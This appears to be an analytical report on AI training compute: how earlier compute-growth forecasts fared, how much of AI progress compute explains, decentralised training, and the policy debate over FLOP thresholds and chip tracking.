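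If each site instead had a 10-terabit-per-second connection, exchanging 32-bit gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 4 seconds rather than 8 days. The sites could probably do much of the exchange while computing and stay synchronised at every step, which avoids DiLoCo's loss in quality. If their links were slower, they could use DiLoCo, and with only ten participants the extrapolated penalty would be about 1.6x instead of 6x.

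Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on these methods. Epoch AI says two of their motives are to use older hardware and to keep a run going when machines fail. It doesn't expect frontier developers to train over the public internet, because they can afford to build more efficient data centres. Better methods for training over slow links may therefore help large developers at least as much as volunteers, by letting developers train one model across sites that would otherwise have to train separate ones.

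## Turning the measurements into a forecast

Since 2018, when OpenAI drew attention to how fast AI compute was growing, forecasters have expected the growth to stop. Several gave dates or amounts, so we can check how accurate they were.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected it to continue for another five years.

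Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could sustain the growth in compute. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of an operation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The most expensive experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the whole research budget of Google or Amazon. Costs would grow 2,000-fold and reach that limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years. On these assumptions, companies could sustain the trend until early 2023 at the latest, and a government willing to spend 1% of American GDP could sustain it until 2024 at the latest.

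In fact, the trend broke much sooner. The table extends it from AlphaGo Zero, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017.

| Model | Released | Compute on the 3.4-month trend | Actual compute | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 300x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,600x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 55,000x |

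Brockman's forecast was wrong by a factor of thousands. Carey's upper bound held, but companies had not run out of money. GPT-4 came out just after the last date Carey gave for companies and reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, far below the supposed limit of $20 billion. AlphaGo Zero also made compute seem to double every 3.4 months rather than about every six, because it was exceptionally large for its time.

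In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion from OpenAI's data. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit must have contributed less to progress than they thought, and that such fast growth could not last. Barring major changes, he expected progress to slow "pretty soon" and AI to be underwhelming when it did. Growth in compute did slow, from roughly 10x a year to 5x, but nearly everything AI companies now sell came later.

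*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, identified a gap in Garfinkel's argument, which is that the conclusion requires knowing how capable AI already is. The post treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or the system is more capable. The post predicted that the 3.4-month trend would end by late 2021, and that by 2024 a training run would use as much computation as a human brain does in 18 years. At the post's figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which GPT-4 passed a year early.

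Researchers at the time wasted a lot of compute, but this did not prove, as some also argued, that compute could not be holding AI back. In DAWNBench, a contest at Stanford, engineers cut the time to train an image classifier on one eight-GPU machine from 15 hours to 3 within four months, mostly with techniques that other researchers knew about but did not use. Researchers who believe that progress depends on ideas will choose experiments that need little compute, so they can have compute to spare even if they are wrong. GPT-3, which improved on GPT-2 largely through scale, suggests that they were at least partly wrong.

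In early 2022, CSET's *AI and Compute* extended the 3.4-month trend again and found that a single training run would cost more than American GDP by June 2026. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only eleven months later. CSET concluded that the trend would soon break, and perhaps already had. It expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to focus more on developing talent.

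CSET was right that the trend could not continue, but compute still kept increasing massively. CSET estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 took about half that much compute, and Grok 4 took 25 times as much as GPT-4. Efficiency also improved, but it did not replace the growth in compute.

Some forecasts about alternative hardware were too optimistic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimated that startups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million, aiming to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. The largest decentralised pretraining run, in March 2026, produced a model roughly as good as Llama 2, from 2023.

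Calculations like Carey's and CSET's show the longest a trend can last, but not how fast compute will grow afterwards. Growth of 5x a year can't last forever either, but it has continued since 2020.

### Compute's share of growth

Growth accounting divides the growth in effective compute between physical compute and better methods. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

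ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 59%

Compute's share is 47% if efficiency grows 6x a year, 41% if it grows 10x, and 35% if it grows 20x. The last two figures probably understate compute's share at the frontier, because part of such rapid efficiency growth comes from distillation, which does not help the leader.

Ho and colleagues published a similar breakdown in their 2024 paper on algorithmic progress. They estimated that training compute had grown about a millionfold since 2014 and that better methods had multiplied its effect by another 22,000, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. They attribute slightly under two-thirds of this growth to physical compute, but their rounded figures give 58%, nearly the same as in the calculation above.

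Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the improvement in the models' predictions among the factors behind it. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the factors. Suppose that more compute alone would cut a model's error from 100 to 40, better methods alone would cut it to 70, and both together would cut it to 28. Compute contributes 60 points if it is added first and 42 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 51 points, which is 71% of the total improvement of 72.

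By this method, larger models and more training text account for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the two models compared. They account for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and 93% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think compute's share grew mainly because compute grew faster, since they found no sign that methods were improving more slowly.

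These figures cover only pretraining up to 2023, so they exclude the later gains from reasoning models. Estimates that include some of those gains range from about half to nine-tenths. But these shares don't show how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly, because that also depends on whether methods would keep improving at the same rate.

### If growth in compute slows

Suppose growth in training compute falls from 5x to 1.5x a year. If methods improve independently of compute, efficiency still grows 3x a year, so effective compute grows 4.5x a year instead of 15x. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 56% of the former pace (ln 4.5 / ln 15).

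The slowdown is much worse if efficiency gains depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for 88% of the gains it identified up to 2023. By the paper's formula, a scale-dependent gain grows as a fixed power of compute, so its logarithm grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. When compute growth falls from 5x to 1.5x a year, these gains slow to ln 1.5 / ln 5, or 25% of their former pace. If the other 12% continue as before, the overall pace of efficiency gains falls to

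0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 ≈ 0.34

of what it was. Efficiency then grows about 1.5x a year, and effective compute grows about 2.2x, or 29% of its former logarithmic pace.

A drop to 1.5x would be severe, but there are reasons to expect at least a milder slowdown. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become 1.4x longer each year, and projects that they will reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that would probably not be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not make up for it with more chips, growth in compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. The leading laboratories are also using a growing share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects that their compute may become more closely tied to total chip production within a few years. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023, according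 to Epoch AI.

The table shows the growth of effective compute as a share of its former logarithmic pace.

| New growth in training compute | No efficiency gains depend on scale | Half of them do | 88% of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year | 88% | 83% | 80% |
| 2.5x a year | 74% | 66% | 59% |
| 1.5x a year | 56% | 40% | 29% |

These are illustrations, not predictions. For a given slowdown in compute, the result is most sensitive to the share of efficiency gains that depends on scale. It is much less sensitive to how fast efficiency was growing beforehand. If efficiency had been growing 6x a year instead of 3x, the bottom row would start at 65% instead of 56%, but end at 30% instead of 29%.

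The estimates in the Rosetta Stone paper roughly imply that when effective compute grows 15x a year, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 5 months. It would double about every 9 months in the 56% case and about every 17 months in the 29% case.

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that future gains will depend on scale as much as those from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule did. Researchers short of compute might look for methods that don't need it, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that they would find it harder to discover methods that work only at large scale.

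### Observations that would change the forecast

The next table lists observations that would support the claim that compute is becoming less important. The values are judgements about what would be hard to explain otherwise.

| Observation | Value that would count | Likely confound | Where to find the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from ten times the compute in models trained the same way | Time horizon becomes less than 1.5x as long (current estimates are 2.3x to 6.2x) | Small models trained on a large model's output look too good | Developers' technical reports and published benchmark scores |
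| Total compute of the leading developers | No growth for two years while abilities improve as fast as before | Shortage of chips or power | Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, which covers five developers |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Growth below 2x a year for two years while abilities improve as fast as before | Developers move compute to other uses or stop publishing figures | Epoch AI's trend estimates |
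| Number of models above a FLOP threshold | Far below the projections to 2030, while abilities improve as fast as before | The projections cover only notable models that developers announce | Epoch AI's model counts |
| Efficiency gains at fixed compute, without help from stronger models | More than 3x a year | Undisclosed distillation and leaked test questions | No regular series, only separate experiments |

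The first observation would be the most informative, because the training method stays fixed. The others are easier to misread. After GPT-4.5, for example, the largest pretraining runs stopped growing for a while, but Transformer attributes this partly to AI companies running out of GPUs.

Evidence that training is moving to other hardware would look different.

| Observation | Value that would count | Likely confound | Where to find the figures |
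|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest decentralised run | 1% of the largest frontier run (now about 0.1%) | Participants may use AI chips or start from a finished model | Projects' own papers and Epoch AI's estimates |
| Cost of training on gaming cards, including servers and electricity | Half the cost on AI chips | Temporary shortages, and speeds that the cards reach only on paper | Manufacturers' specifications and retail prices |
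| Largest model trained without AI chips | 1% of the compute of the largest frontier run | Many scientific supercomputers contain AI chips | Developers' papers and Epoch AI's model database |
| Language model trained on analog, optical or similar devices | A billion parameters, with the device doing most of the arithmetic | Ordinary chips may do most of the work | Research papers |

### What would happen to forecasts based on compute

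If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, forecasters can still use compute as long as they count effective compute. If compute grows more slowly, the link between compute and ability remains, but every milestone takes longer to reach. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 2.6 years at 15x a year, 4.6 years at 4.5x and 8.8 years at 2.2x. If efficiency gains depend on scale, a forecast that extends their past rate would miss much of this delay.

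Weaker returns at the frontier would matter more, because extra compute would no longer reliably improve ability, but there is little sign of them so far.

A move to other hardware would affect forecasts only if it added a lot of compute. Forecasters who count only AI chips would then underestimate the total, though at present the error would be small.

### The case for and against FLOP thresholds

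*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that subjects developers to more scrutiny if a quantity such as training compute exceeds a set value. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order set one at 10^26 until the government revoked the order in January 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for an ability falls 3x a year, an ability that now requires 10^27 FLOP will require 10^24 in a little over six years. If it falls 10x a year, the same drop will take three years.

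Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that a fixed threshold affects more small developers as compute gets cheaper, but that raising it to spare them can let powerful, efficiently trained models escape scrutiny. California's SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated the next generation of frontier models, would probably not have covered OpenAI's o1-preview. Later versions of the bill applied only if training also cost more than $100 million. That condition protects small developers as compute gets cheaper, but lets models trained with even more compute go unregulated.

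*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether developers report their compute accurately. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds impose no obligations on inference, even though longer reasoning can improve a model's results without further training.

The main argument for thresholds is that the alternatives are worse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that risk is hard to assess directly, whereas regulators can count compute objectively and act early. It acknowledges that better methods will soon make any fixed number outdated, but notes that the European Commission can update its threshold without full approval from the European Parliament. Thresholds also put little burden on the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)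 notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Beyond Training* itself would keep thresholds as a first filter.

Which side is right depends on the purpose of the threshold. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers can rise with the frontier, and works as long as the best models take far more compute than most others. One meant to stop the spread of a particular dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to train. If the compute needed falls 5x to 20x a year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 within 9 to 17 months, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

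Barnett addresses the second purpose. A ban on using more than a certain amount of compute works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. As methods improve, governments would first have to lower the limit and then monitor ever smaller clusters, so Barnett would also restrict research into better methods. He thinks the spread of hardware is difficult to reverse, but progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse.

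A threshold also does little about a dangerous model that already exists. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and the parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte. Once someone releases a dangerous model, governments would have to control the hardware that can run it.

### Whether governments could still track chips

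Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could evade oversight by splitting a training run among several cloud providers, which they call compute structuring. The run's total compute would still exceed a legal threshold, but each provider would see only part of it. Hyperdimensional points out that rules requiring data centres to identify only their largest customers also show evaders how small to make each part. Network traffic might not reveal the run either, because the machines exchange updates rarely and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern.

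In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue the opposite. They say only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train frontier models, even if the training is spread across several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about large customers. Anyone building secretly would still need conspicuous data centres and a lot of optical fibre. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI is less certain that this applies to reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and so might not need such data centres or that much fibre.

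The record so far supports Heim and Pilz on frontier models, since the largest decentralised run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Kryś and colleagues also expect chips and export controls to remain important, because new training methods let developers use scattered chips without reducing the compute they need. They suggest that export controls should also take into account memory speed and the links inside servers, which is sensible given how much slow links limit gaming cards.

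Barnett's worry is more convincing for dangerous abilities below the frontier. He points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if most of the world's chips are in large, visible data centres. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, 10,000 H100s could perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-4 took to train. Those 10,000 chips are equivalent to under 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

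Barnett proposes that governments locate existing stocks of AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and keep chip production concentrated. He would also encourage small buyers to rent compute in large data centres instead of owning chips. He describes the burden as relatively small, though companies and universities that want their own hardware may disagree. Because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, he recommends acting before there is clear evidence of a problem.

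Hyperdimensional argues that governments should assume by default that they do not control AI, and should build institutions that can maintain order anyway. That advice becomes more important if the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling. Chip tracking would then only delay the spread of that ability, and governments would need to use the delay to prepare.
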